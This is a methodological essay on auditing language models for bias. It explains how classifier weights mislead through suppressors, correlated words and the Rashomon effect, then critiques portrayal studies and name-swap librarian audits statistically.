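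Methods that don't read weights have the same problem. Shuffling "regards" among the references cuts the classifier's accuracy from 70% to 60%, so permutation credits the word with ten percentage points. SHAP, if it treats the words as independent, gives it −1.79 × (1 − 0.5), or about −0.9, in every reference that contains it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists LIME, integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP among the methods that credit suppressors. It also points out that suppressors pass a common check on explanations, which is to delete the top features and see whether accuracy falls, because deleting a suppressor does lower accuracy.

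A suppressor's weight can even exceed that of the informative feature. In a second example from the 2013 paper, one channel correlates with the group at 0.83 and the other at 0.04. The best classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the empty channel twice the weight of the useful one. In general, for two features of which only the first is informative,

w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁ / σ₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise's standard deviations. If the noise is uncorrelated, the second feature gets no weight. Most pairs of words in a collection are only weakly correlated, so most of the words at the top of a published list are probably not suppressors. But stock phrases, shared topics and differences in length tie many words together, and nothing in the list marks the ones to distrust.

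A significance test won't find them either. In simulations by Haufe and colleagues, the false weights were highly stable from one dataset to the next and would have passed such a test. The filter that Wang and colleagues applied to their library replies, for instance, removes words that got their weights by luck, but it wouldn't remove a suppressor, which gets its weight because it helps the classifier.

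### From weights to patterns

The 2013 paper offers a correction. It turns the weights into what it calls an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each feature reflects the score that the classifier calculates. For a classifier with one score, the formula is

a = Σw / var(score)

where w is the list of weights and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the word counts. Each entry of a is the covariance between one word and the score, divided by the score's variance.

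In the example with equal numbers of men and women, the variance of "warm" is 0.49, the variance of "regards" is 0.25, and their covariance is also 0.25. With weights of +1 for "warm" and −1 for "regards", their entries are 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Dividing both by the variance of the score, which is 0.24, gives a pattern of 1 for "warm" and 0 for the sign-off "regards".

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels and 1,000 measurements, where they knew which channels carried the signal. The raw weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44. After the correction, they correlated at between 0.96 and 0.99. A much simpler calculation, the covariance between each channel and the group label, did equally well.

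That last result is expected, because for a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the correction reduces to the covariance of each feature with the label, which can be calculated without the classifier. With logistic regression or a penalty, the match is only approximate. Brain researchers sometimes need the correction because the signal they are looking for has no label. An audit always has the label, so researchers can compare the words directly, as Monroe and colleagues recommended. The classifier's accuracy is still a useful check, since Haufe and colleagues advise that it may indicate whether a pattern is worth interpreting.

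A corrected list will still include words that only accompany an affected word, such as "warm" in the example with the children. But those words also differ between the groups, so a reader who checks the references will find the difference.

### Words that occur together

Related words can distort each other's weights even without a suppressor. Suppose 100 references for women and 100 for men use "warm" and "caring" as follows.

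| Words in the reference | Women's references | Men's references |
|---|---|---|
| "warm" and "caring" | 40 | 20 |
| "warm" only | 30 | 5 |
| neither | 30 | 75 |

The audited model uses "caring" twice as often for women as for men. Logistic regression without a penalty nevertheless gives "warm" a weight of +2.71 and "caring" a weight of −1.10, which makes "caring" a sign of a man. The first two rows show why. A reference with "warm" but not "caring" is six times as likely to be a woman's as a man's, while one with both words is only twice as likely, so adding "caring" to a text that already has "warm" lowers the odds that it is a woman's. The minus sign is correct for guessing the group, but it is backwards as a description of how the model portrays women.

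If the two words always occurred together, the data would determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 1 and 0, of 0.5 and 0.5, or of 3 and −2 give every reference the same score, so the choice between them depends on the penalty on large weights. Two kinds of penalty are common. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, which come to 1, 0.5 and 13, so the equal split has the lowest penalty. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute sizes, which come to 1, 1 and 5, so the first two options tie. Real words are never perfect duplicates, and with an L1 penalty the whole weight often goes to whichever word happens to fit that sample slightly better, while the other gets zero.

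The choice of penalty affects which words top the list when the audited model expresses a stereotype in many interchangeable ways. For example, ten near-synonyms for "warm" might share a total weight of 1, while one unrelated word, "punctual", has a weight of 0.3. With an L2 penalty, each synonym gets about 0.1, so "punctual" tops the list. With an L1 penalty, one synonym tops the list and the other nine drop off it, which makes it look as if the model overuses only that one adjective.

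In the 2013 simulations, the weights' correlation with the truth rose to 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Haufe and colleagues still warn against relying on a penalty to fix the problem. A short list of non-zero weights doesn't mean that the groups differ in only a few features, because words with zero weight may differ just as much between the groups.

### Equally good classifiers, different lists

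The choice of penalty, like many other decisions, can reorder a list while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, which says that a class of functions often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

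Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose examining all the good classifiers together. They first choose a reference classifier and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is every classifier of a given type whose expected loss, a measure of its errors, is at most ε above that of the reference. For each member they define its reliance on a feature:

model reliance = loss with the feature scrambled / loss with the feature intact

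A reliance of 1 means that the classifier doesn't rely on the feature, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. In the "warm regards" example, scrambling "regards" raises the share of errors from 30% to 40%, so the reliance is 1.33. The lowest and highest values in the Rashomon set form a range called model class reliance. If the top of the range is low, no good classifier depends much on the feature, and researchers can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good classifier has to use it.

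Fisher and colleagues developed the method partly to study COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Because nobody outside the company could inspect the program's formula, they looked at the range of reliance on race and sex among models that reproduced its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their unmeasured proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did.

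For an audit, the range is less misleading than a single ranking, but it measures how much classifiers need a word, not how much the audited model overuses it. Each of the ten near-synonyms for "warm" would have a range that starts near 1, because the other nine can replace it, even if the audited model overuses all ten for women. The range for "regards" errs in the other direction. It starts well above 1 because no classifier that has only "warm" and "regards" to work with can come close to 70% accuracy without "regards". A word that every good classifier relies on is not a quirk of one training run, but it could still be a suppressor.

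Researchers can now list or describe the whole Rashomon set for decision trees and for the family of models that includes logistic regression, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, but Fisher and colleagues described the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that existing importance measures are unstable when calculated for a Rashomon set. A substitute that needs less computation is to retrain the classifier many times on different samples and with different penalties, and report how often each word reaches the top 20.

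### True to the model or true to the data

Whether all this counts against the method depends on what the list is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that some explanations should describe a particular model and others the world behind the data, and that an explanation that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

Chen and colleagues compare two versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. The interventional version makes the usual assumption that features are independent. The observational version takes correlations into account, so if "regards" is in the text, it treats "warm" as probably present too. In one test, they trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no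 credit, while the observational version gave it some because it correlates with features in the model, such as waist size.

Whether the interventional or the observational ranking is better depends on what the user wants to know. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision. When Chen and colleagues let hypothetical applicants reset their top-ranked features to average values, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. A cancer researcher wants to know which genes matter, regardless of the particular model. To test this case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a linear model with an L1 penalty, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A model that combined L1 and L2 penalties spread the credit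 among correlated genes by itself, and did about as well with the interventional ranking. That model took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

An audit resembles the gene study because nobody will use the group classifier to make decisions, and researchers can discard it once they have the list of words. Yet Chen and colleagues note that reading a linear model's weights is an interventional style of explanation. Auditors who publish ranked weights are therefore showing which words change the classifier's output, which is what the loan applicant needs to know about a model. They mean to show which words are related to the group in the data, as the geneticist does with genes and an outcome.

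Switching to the observational version would only partly fix this. It spreads credit among related words, which helps with the ten synonyms, but Haufe and colleagues list it among the methods that credit suppressors. In the "warm regards" example, knowing about the sign-off helps to interpret "warm" whichever version the researcher uses.

*xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, divides the question further, into questions about one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the process that generated the data. Even the third, which sounds like what an audit needs, has the difficulty that Monroe and colleagues raised, that a classifier works backwards from the words to the group. *xplainfi* defines the third question through the best possible prediction of the target variable from the features, and the best possible prediction of a name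 from the words of a reference still subtracts the sign-offs. More data and a better classifier would only make the weight of "regards" more precise.

Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should first define what makes a feature irrelevant, then choose a method that fits that definition. In an audit, a word would be irrelevant if changing the name didn't change how often the word appears, which can be tested by directly comparing the word's frequency across names.

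The direct approach can extend beyond single words. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) trains a scoring function to find the feature of a text that a treatment changes, after accounting for the context in which the text was written. The method was tested on formal and informal writing about entertainment and relationships, with formality as the feature to find. Texts became more formal when the method shifted them in the direction it had learned. The experiment was partly synthetic and had a known answer. A subtle stereotype would be harder than formality to recover and then recognise.

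### What chance accuracy leaves open

A classifier can give weight to a word whose use doesn't differ between the groups, and it can miss differences that do exist. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains that when two collections differ, accuracy rises above chance only if the classifier finds the difference.

Accuracy therefore sets a minimum for how different the texts are and no maximum. For two groups of equal size, the best possible accuracy is

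½ × (1 + D)

where D is the largest gap between the groups in the probability of any type of text. If a classifier's true accuracy is 70%, D must be at least 0.4. In the "warm regards" example it is exactly that, the gap between 60% and 20%. If the accuracy is 50%, D could be anything from 0 to 1, because a different classifier might do better.

Raskutti and colleagues use the "exclusive or", a rule that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, to show how a difference can go undetected. Suppose that "brilliant" and "careful" each appear in half of the women's references and half of the men's. Every reference for a woman contains both words or neither, while every reference for a man contains exactly one. Comparing the frequencies of single words shows no difference, and logistic regression gives both words a weight of zero and stays at 50% accuracy. A classifier with a column for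 the combination would be right every time. Flexible classifiers can therefore find differences that word counts miss, though a researcher who finds such a rule will have trouble expressing it as a ranked list of words.

Removing features can hide differences between groups, as can using a classifier that cannot combine features. An auditor has to remove names and pronouns, but doing so also hides any tendency of the audited model to avoid pronouns for one group. A short word list, such as the one Wang and colleagues used, would also hide differences in any word too rare to be on the list.

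Even a suitable classifier may have too little text to detect a difference. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, 2016) examines a simple case, testing whether two bell-shaped distributions have the same average. Comparing a standard linear classifier's accuracy with chance was nearly as good as the best possible test, though it may be weaker than a direct test by a small constant factor. In an ordinary audit, the size of the test set is likely to matter more. With 200 test references and an accuracy of 52%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 59%. The team could report that this classifier, with these features, probably has a true accuracy below 60%, but not that the model writes the same references for women and men.

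## Experiments that ask a model to portray people

A portrayal experiment asks the audited model to describe, or speak as, a person of a given identity. Classifiers usually separate the resulting texts by identity far better than chance, but working out what the separation means is harder. This difficulty already arose in the study that supplied the method, in which all the writers were human.

### Portrayals written by people

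Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea recruited Black and white crowd-workers across the United States for *Surfacing racial stereotypes through identity portrayal* (2022), according to Cheng and colleagues, who borrowed the study's prompts. The workers described themselves and also wrote imagined accounts of being Black or white. The imagined accounts of being Black contained more stereotypes and generalizations than the imagined accounts of being white or either group's self-descriptions. Kambhatla and colleagues also trained an SVM to find the features that distinguished portrayals of Black people from those of white people.

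The self-descriptions are the most useful part of this design. If a word distinguishes the imagined portrayals of Black people but Black writers seldom use it about themselves, it probably reflects other people's ideas about Black people. A language model has no race, so everything it writes in such an experiment is an imagined portrayal, and the self-descriptions needed for comparison have to come from another source.

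Even the human comparison was imperfect, because only one of its two prompts named a race. The prompt for the imagined texts was "Imagine you are [race] and describe yourself", while the prompt for the self-descriptions was "Describe yourself". A person or language model told to imagine being Black will probably write about race because the prompt mentions it, whether or not a stereotype is involved.

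### Marked Personas

Cheng and colleagues gave this kind of prompt to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in late 2022 and the spring of 2023. The models are long out of date, but later studies still copy the design. Five ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and white) combined with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary) gave 15 groups. Each model wrote 15 descriptions of each group from each of six prompts, for a total of 2,700 across the two models.

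Before training the SVMs, Cheng and colleagues removed pronouns and explicit references to gender, race and ethnicity. They trained on 80% of the descriptions and tested on the rest. Average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the groups are easy to tell apart, but they don't report a chance level for these figures. If the classifier had to pick one group out of 15, guessing would be right 6.7% of the time, and 92% would be far above chance. If the figures are averages over one-vs-all classifiers, the chance level is 93% for the 15 combined groups, 80% for the five ethnicities and 67% for the three genders. That averages 87% over all 23 classifiers, so 92% would be a modest improvement.

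The descriptions look easy to tell apart. GPT-4 described one Asian woman as having almond-shaped eyes that "hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry", and a white man as having skin that reddens if he forgets his sunscreen.

Some of the SVM's accuracy probably came from recognizing the label in the prompt, which the model had repeated in a slightly different form. The SVM's ten most influential words included "middle" and "east" for GPT-3.5's Middle Eastern descriptions, and "american" and "america", presumably from "Latin American", for GPT-4's Latine descriptions.

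### The words and how well they hold up

The main word lists come from Monroe and colleagues' log-odds method, not from the SVM. Cheng and colleagues chose white people and men as the groups to compare everyone else with, based on markedness, the linguistic idea that people tend to leave the default category unmentioned and label the others. In GPT-4's descriptions, the words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky", those for Latina women "vibrant", "curvaceous" and "rhythm", and those for Black women "strength", "resilience" and "braids". The words for white people included "blue", "freckles" and "rosy".

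Cheng and colleagues describe no correction for testing many words in the main text or the appendices on method. Their double requirement for combined identities is also less strict than it sounds. For Black women, both comparisons use the same 90 descriptions, so a word that is common in them by chance is likely to pass both. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, about 12 in every 1,000 words with no real difference would pass both tests, compared with 25 for a single test.

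This objection is fairly weak for the best-known words because they turned up in both models. Both GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's lists include "petite" for Asian women and "vibrant" for Latina women, and GPT-3.5's list for Black women has "resilient" where GPT-4's has "resilience". The lesser-known words are more doubtful. GPT-4's full list for men has dozens of words, including "closely" and "bridge", and some of them may well be there by chance.

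In GPT-4's descriptions, the SVM and the log-odds method agree very well on the five ethnicities taken alone, where all of the SVM's top ten words also passed the z-score test. The methods agree much less on combined identities. In GPT-4's descriptions, eight of the SVM's top ten words for Black women passed, seven for Middle Eastern women, six for Asian women and only three for Latina women. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were two, four, two and one, in the same order.

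That doesn't make the SVM wrong, since it compares Latina women with all the other groups, while the log-odds test compares them with white people and with men. But it does affect how to interpret Cheng and colleagues' argument that the portrayals of Latina women fit "tropicalism", a stock image of brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music. For GPT-3.5, part of their evidence is that the SVM picked out "spicy" and "brown", but neither word passed the log-odds test, for Latina women or for Latine people in general. The case for tropicalism would be more convincing if it used only words like "vibrant", which did pass.

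Cheng and colleagues used the human-written texts from 2022 as a baseline. They took lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans from an earlier psychological study and counted the listed words in the texts. The models used more of these words than the human writers did, but kept to agreeable ones, such as "tall" and "athletic". The human writers used a wider range, including hostile terms. GPT-3.5 even used words from the list of stereotypes about Black Americans more often for white people than for Black people, so the count alone would have suggested that it showed little bias.

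The pattern also appeared when the models wrote stories instead of self-descriptions (30 for each group), so it doesn't depend on asking for a description of someone's appearance. The only significant words for the default groups, apart from explicit labels, were "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and stories about women of colour featured characters who were "determined" and had "dreams". ChatGPT's refusals depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It refused two of the six prompts every time, refused two others 77% and 67% of the time, and never refused the last two. Cheng and colleagues analysed only its responses to those last two, so its word lists describe what it writes when it doesn't refuse, which is a small part of how it handles the topic.

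### Names instead of labels

In *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024) asked four models to invent characters for an educational game, given only a first name. The names came from their dataset, GlobalBias, which has 400 names, ten for each of 40 groups such as Japanese women or Greek men. For each character, the models filled in a form with fields such as age, hobbies, occupation, height, skin colour and religion. The prompt also told them to treat all names alike and avoid stereotypes. Each model produced 1,200 profiles, three for each name. Siddique et al. then trained an SVM on 70% of the profiles to identify the group, and tested it on the remaining 30%.

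| What the SVM had to identify | Chance level | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 40 groups | 2.5% | 33.3% | 26.4% | 21.7% | 18.3% |
| One of 20 ethnicities | 5% | 38.6% | 36.1% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| One of two genders | 50% | 93.9% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

All of these accuracies are far above chance, so the instruction to avoid stereotypes did not make the profiles alike. Siddique and colleagues also conclude that larger models produce more stereotyped output. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only four models and the developers of three of them have not published their size. With 360 test profiles, an accuracy on the 40 groups has a standard error of 2 to 2.5 percentage points. The gap between Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 could easily be due to chance, and the gap between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o is about two standard errors.

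The names were also unusually easy to associate with a group. Siddique and colleagues grouped candidate names by their embeddings from an OpenAI model and chose most of the names from clusters that one group clearly dominated. They left out gender-neutral names. This is a sensible way to make sure the names signal identity, but it means the accuracies are for typical names. Profiles of people whose names fit no single group would probably be harder to classify.

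### Which features mattered

Siddique and colleagues tested which fields the SVM relied on by removing one at a time and measuring accuracy again. They report that religion mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy on the 40 groups by 8.0 points for GPT-4o, 4.8 for GPT-3.5, 4.1 for Llama 3 and 3.6 for Claude 3 Opus. For Claude 3 Opus, removing height lowered accuracy by the same amount.

Most of the other entries are too small to interpret. Of the 52 changes in accuracy (13 fields for each of four models), 43 are no larger than 2.5 points. One profile accounts for 0.3 points, so many entries mean that one to five profiles were classified differently. Nearly half of the 52 changes are increases, meaning that the classifier did better with less information. This is roughly what one would expect if most fields made little difference and the changes varied around zero.

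The standard error of a single accuracy is only a rough guide here, because the test presumably uses the same profiles before and after a field is removed. The significance of a change depends on how many answers switched from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Siddique and colleagues report only the net change, which for Claude 3 Opus was 13 fewer correct answers when religion was removed. That drop is clearly real if 13 answers became wrong and none improved, but it could be chance if 40 became wrong and 27 improved.

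Some of their conclusions rest on differences too small to support them. They argue that combined identities are more than the sum of their parts because, for Claude 3 Opus, sexual orientation helped to identify gender and ethnicity together without helping to identify either one alone. The improvement was 0.6 points, or two profiles out of 360. That isn't evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be true for other reasons.

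The effect of religion is much clearer when the SVM has to identify only ethnicity. Removing the religion field then lowers the score by 6.4 to 11.4 points, the largest drop for every model. When the SVM has to identify only gender, height matters most, and removing it lowers the score by 4.7 to 10.0 points. Neither result is very surprising. Men are taller than women on average, so using height to identify women does not reveal a stereotype.

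### The same names in training and testing

Siddique and colleagues divided the profiles so that each group was proportionally represented in the training and test data. They don't mention keeping all three profiles for a name in the same set. If they divided the profiles at random within each group, about 93% of the test profiles shared a name with at least one training profile.

The SVM's input did not include the name, but a model may give the same name a similar profile each time. Claude 3 Opus made Kazuyo a calm 45-year-old librarian who grows bonsai and follows Shinto. If its other two Kazuyos were also librarians with bonsai trees, the SVM could classify this one by its resemblance to them, without learning anything that applies to other Japanese women. Accuracy would then be higher than group differences alone would produce.

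An easy remedy is to train on seven of a group's ten names and test on the other three. Accuracy would probably fall but stay above chance, because the most distinctive words were shared within groups. For instance, in Llama 3's profiles, "Shinto" stood out for both Japanese groups and "Hindu" for both Indian ones.

The order of generation could also matter, because the prompt asked for profiles for a whole list of names at once and profiles from the same request are not independent. If names from one group went into the same request, their profiles might share incidental details. If the lists were mixed, the model might have made neighbouring characters different from one another.

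### Associations in single sentences

GlobalBias also includes a test that doesn't use a classifier. Siddique and colleagues combined the 400 names with 730 descriptors, such as "good at math", in three sentence templates, which gives 876,000 sentences. For each sentence they calculated perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and adjusted it because some names are rarer than others. They counted a group as associated with a descriptor if its adjusted perplexity was significantly low compared with the other groups, at the 1% level.

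In Llama 3 8B, 147 of the 730 descriptors had at least one such group. For each descriptor, 40 groups each had a 1% chance of qualifying. If the scores were independent and bell-shaped, about 240 descriptors would have had at least one qualifying group even if the names made no difference. The count is therefore no evidence of bias, and any evidence has to come from which groups qualified for which descriptors.

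Some associations are hard to dismiss, such as "terrorist" for Arab men. Others can be far from stereotypes. Indian women's names were associated with "married", "unmarried", "single" and "engaged", and English women's names with both "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Since "married" and "unmarried" are opposites, they probably appear because marriage is a common topic in texts that contain Indian women's names.

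### Concepts in stories

Two recent studies of stories count how often a feature occurs with each identity and test the difference, instead of using a group classifier. This avoids suppressors and unstable weights. But the method still requires identifying the features in each story, and both studies use language models to do that.

Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, asked three small open models for stories of up to ten sentences, set in places such as a bank or a hospital. In the main version, each story had two characters who differed in gender, race or religion, and each model wrote more than 29,000 stories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then listed each character's main traits, split compound traits and discarded those that belong to an identity by definition. A separate program merged traits with similar meanings. For each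 type of place, Pan and colleagues kept a trait if its distribution across identities was significant at the 0.05 level in a chi-squared test, and if its score was above zero:

score = (n_A − n_min) / N_A

Here n_A is the number of trait lists for identity A that contain the trait, n_min is the smallest such number among the other identities, and N_A is the total number of lists for A.

Pan and colleagues' formula compares identity A only with the group for which the trait is least common. A high score therefore doesn't show, as they say it does, that the trait is much more common for A than for any other identity. With four races, up to three can score above zero on the same trait. In the published results, both white and Asian characters are associated with being "nervous" in healthcare settings, and both Asian and Middle Eastern characters with being a "medical professional". This is one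 reason the study finds several hundred associations for every race and religion. Pan and colleagues also don't describe any correction for the number of traits tested.

The differences behind these associations are mostly very small. In the appendix to the preprint, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025) report average scores between 0.0018 and 0.0070. By their definition, a score of 0.002 means the trait appears in an extra 0.2% of an identity's lists.

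The same appendix shows that only two names represent each race, one male and one female, with the race stated after the name, as in "Lamar, black race" and "Zuri, black race". Any quirk in how a model writes about a character called Zuri would count as a finding about Black people, and more stories about Zuri would make the quirk more statistically significant. The gender comparison is better in this respect because it uses five names for each gender and no label.

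When Llama 3.2 3B wrote about one character at a time, the trait most strongly associated with women was "determined". When a story included both a woman and a man, the top traits for women became "nervous" and "experienced anxiety", while men were associated with "supports a friend". A single list of words couldn't describe how this model portrays women, because the portrayal depends on who else is in the story.

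Some of these traits may come from the extracting model, Qwen3-32B, rather than from the stories. Its input included the characters' names, so it could have labelled the same behaviour as anxious in Emily and thoughtful in John. Pan and colleagues checked 50 stories by hand and found that 93% of the extracted traits were correct and that few were missing. But these are overall figures, and an error that favours one gender could easily go unnoticed, especially when the differences are fractions of a percentage point. Giving the extracting model copies of the stories with the names swapped would test this directly.

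### StereoTales

Le Jeune and colleagues studied 23 models. They combined each of 79 attribute values, such as "low income" or "Buddhist", with each of 36 situations, from playing chess to going to jail. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages. Each model wrote one story of about 200 words for each prompt, or 2,844 stories per language. Three language models then extracted each main character's profile on 19 dimensions.

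The main measure is lift, the factor by which fixing one attribute raises the frequency of another:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 5% of all characters work in the arts but 15% of nonbinary characters do, the lift is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues first tested whether two dimensions were related, then tested individual pairs of values, and corrected for multiple testing at both stages. These tests and the minimum lift of 2 form a much stricter filter than a z-score cutoff of 1.96 or an uncorrected chi-squared test.

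In an online summary, Le Jeune and colleagues report that several of the surviving associations appear in all 23 models, including nonbinary characters working in the arts (a lift of 2.9) and conservatives being retired (2.7). When the prompt specified a career in business, finance or law, 12 models made the character Jewish unusually often, with a lift of 8.8. The association was weaker in the other direction, with nine models giving a character specified as Jewish such a career unusually often, at a lift of 2.4.

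A high lift can still describe a rare event. If 0.5% of all characters were Jewish, a lift of 8.8 would mean that 4.4% of the financiers were Jewish. One model has a lift of 117 for children being asexual, which probably reflects a few stories or some odd extractions.

The opposite happens for common attributes, because lift can never exceed 1 / P(b). GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its main characters women. If that share also holds in the stories that specify a profession, the highest possible lift for "woman" is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Even if every secretary in GPT-5.4's stories were a woman, the association would still fall below the threshold. Only six of the 23 models have a recorded link from administrative work to women, but this doesn't show that the other 17 lack the link.

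Le Jeune and colleagues tested enough models and languages to check claims that earlier studies based on a few cases. They found no detectable difference between large and small models in the number of harmful associations, which counts against the conclusion from GlobalBias that larger models stereotype more. Models with higher user ratings showed a weak tendency to produce more of these associations. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt reduced their number, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters didn't. The instruction in the GlobalBias prompt may therefore have reduced stereotyping somewhat, even though the profiles remained easy to separate.

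About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education, and the link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages spoken in developing countries. All the classifier studies described above used English, so their word lists may be a poor guide to how the same models portray people in Hindi or Arabic.

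Le Jeune and colleagues don't interpret their associations causally, because one attribute may stand in for another. In English, for example, they suspect that "Christian" led the model to imagine a working-class Latin American character, and that other stereotypes in the story followed from this. They are right to be cautious about how an attribute affects a story, but they could be slightly more confident that it does. Every attribute value appeared with the same 36 situations, so any difference in the stories came from the attribute in the prompt, apart from chance and extraction errors.

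Fixed categories also limit what the study can find. A profile with 19 dimensions can record that a character is a woman from East Asia with a degree, but not that she is described as "petite" or "resilient". Counting words would find these descriptions, though the list would be longer and messier.

### What naming an identity invites

Portrayal experiments are a good way to find out which ideas a model attaches to an identity when the identity is the topic. The evidence is strongest where different methods and models agree, as they do in linking Asian women with being petite and nonbinary people with being artists. This is what matters when people ask language models for stories, marketing personas or simulated survey respondents, because the portrayal is what they asked for.

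The classifier's accuracy, however, is a poor measure of how stereotyped the portrayals are. A model is likely to mention an identity that the prompt names. Suppose it describes Korean women and Mexican men with equally rich and varied lives, but sets the first in Busan or Seoul and the second in Oaxaca or Puebla. A classifier could separate the two sets perfectly by their place names. It could also separate them perfectly if the model repeated one cliché for every Korean woman and another for every Mexican man. Masking the words "Korean" and "Mexican" would not prevent this in either case.

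Low separability isn't obviously the right goal either. Siddique and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of less stereotyping, but their form required a religion for every character, and most people in Thailand are Buddhist. A model that followed real proportions would make its Thai characters easier for the classifier to identify. One that assigned religions at random would lower the classifier's accuracy, but it would portray an implausible number of Thai people as Mormon. Calling the first model biased requires a definition of a fair set of portrayals.

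The share of a group's portrayals that contain the same idea is more informative than the classifier's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues calculated this share for "resilient" and "resilience", which appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour and in fewer than 10% of the descriptions of most other groups. The share can be compared with how people describe themselves, as in the 2022 study. It also falls if the model starts to write more varied characters, while the classifier's accuracy might not change.

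None of these experiments measures how a model treats its users. When someone called Kazuyo asks for help with a mortgage, only her name suggests her identity, and she hasn't asked the model to describe a Japanese woman. The model could give her the same advice as everyone else, or worse advice, whether or not the characters in its fiction are stereotyped.

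## Audits that change only the user's name

In a name-swap audit, researchers take an ordinary request where the user's identity is incidental and change only the signals of who is asking. Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on models acting as librarians. In their procedure, the Fairness Evaluation Protocol, they first used group classifiers to check whether the replies differed between groups, then looked for the words responsible.

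### Emails to a librarian

Every request was an email asking a university library for articles on the subject of a special collection, an explanation of how the university's sports teams got their name, or the city's population in 1963 and 1993. A program filled in the details for one of 30 American institutions and instructed the audited model to answer as a "helpful, respectful, and honest librarian" there.

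Each email ended with a name, such as Malik Robinson. The first name suggested the user's sex, and the surname suggested one of six racial or ethnic groups. A line below the name stated whether the user was an undergraduate, a graduate student, a member of the faculty or staff, an alumnus or an outsider. The program chose the question, institution and role at random, and divided the emails equally among the 12 combinations of sex and race.

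Six models answered the emails: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B. Each received 2,500 emails, 500 in each of five runs. Gemini's total fell to 1,976 after Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and failed replies, but the groups were still nearly equal in size.

Wang and colleagues then converted the replies into TF-IDF scores for 120 words, or 60 for Claude and Gemma-2, whose replies were shorter. They trained three classifiers on these scores: logistic regression, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The neural network and XGBoost can detect combinations of words that logistic regression misses. Each run served as one part in five-fold cross-validation. They counted the average accuracy as significant if it differed from chance with a p-value below 0.0028, a threshold that allows for 18 tests.

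If at least one classifier passed, Wang and colleagues then analysed the words with the unpenalised logistic regression and the two filters described earlier, one for significance and one for the size of the weight.

### What the classifiers could guess

The table gives the accuracy of whichever of the three classifiers did best.

| Audited model | Race or ethnicity (chance level 16.7%) | Sex (chance level 50%) | Role (chance level 16.7%) |
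|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 18.6% | 55.0% | 27.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 18.0% | 51.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 17.8% | 51.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 16.4% | 50.7% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9% | 51.9% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues report only one result for race and only one for sex as significant, both from logistic regression on Llama-3.1's replies. The race result was 18.6%, and no individual word explained it. The sex result was 55.0%. Classifiers that used function words instead of content words did no better on race.

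The results for role are much stronger. Of the 18 combinations of model and classifier, 17 were significant, so the protocol can detect differences of this kind when they are large enough. Ten words, including "thank", "research" and "access", had significant weights in at least two models. None of the ten names a role, so the classifiers weren't simply detecting replies that repeated the user's role. Whether a librarian should adapt to a user's role at all is a question of values. The results for role and race also aren't directly comparable, because the role was explicit in the email and the race was only implied.

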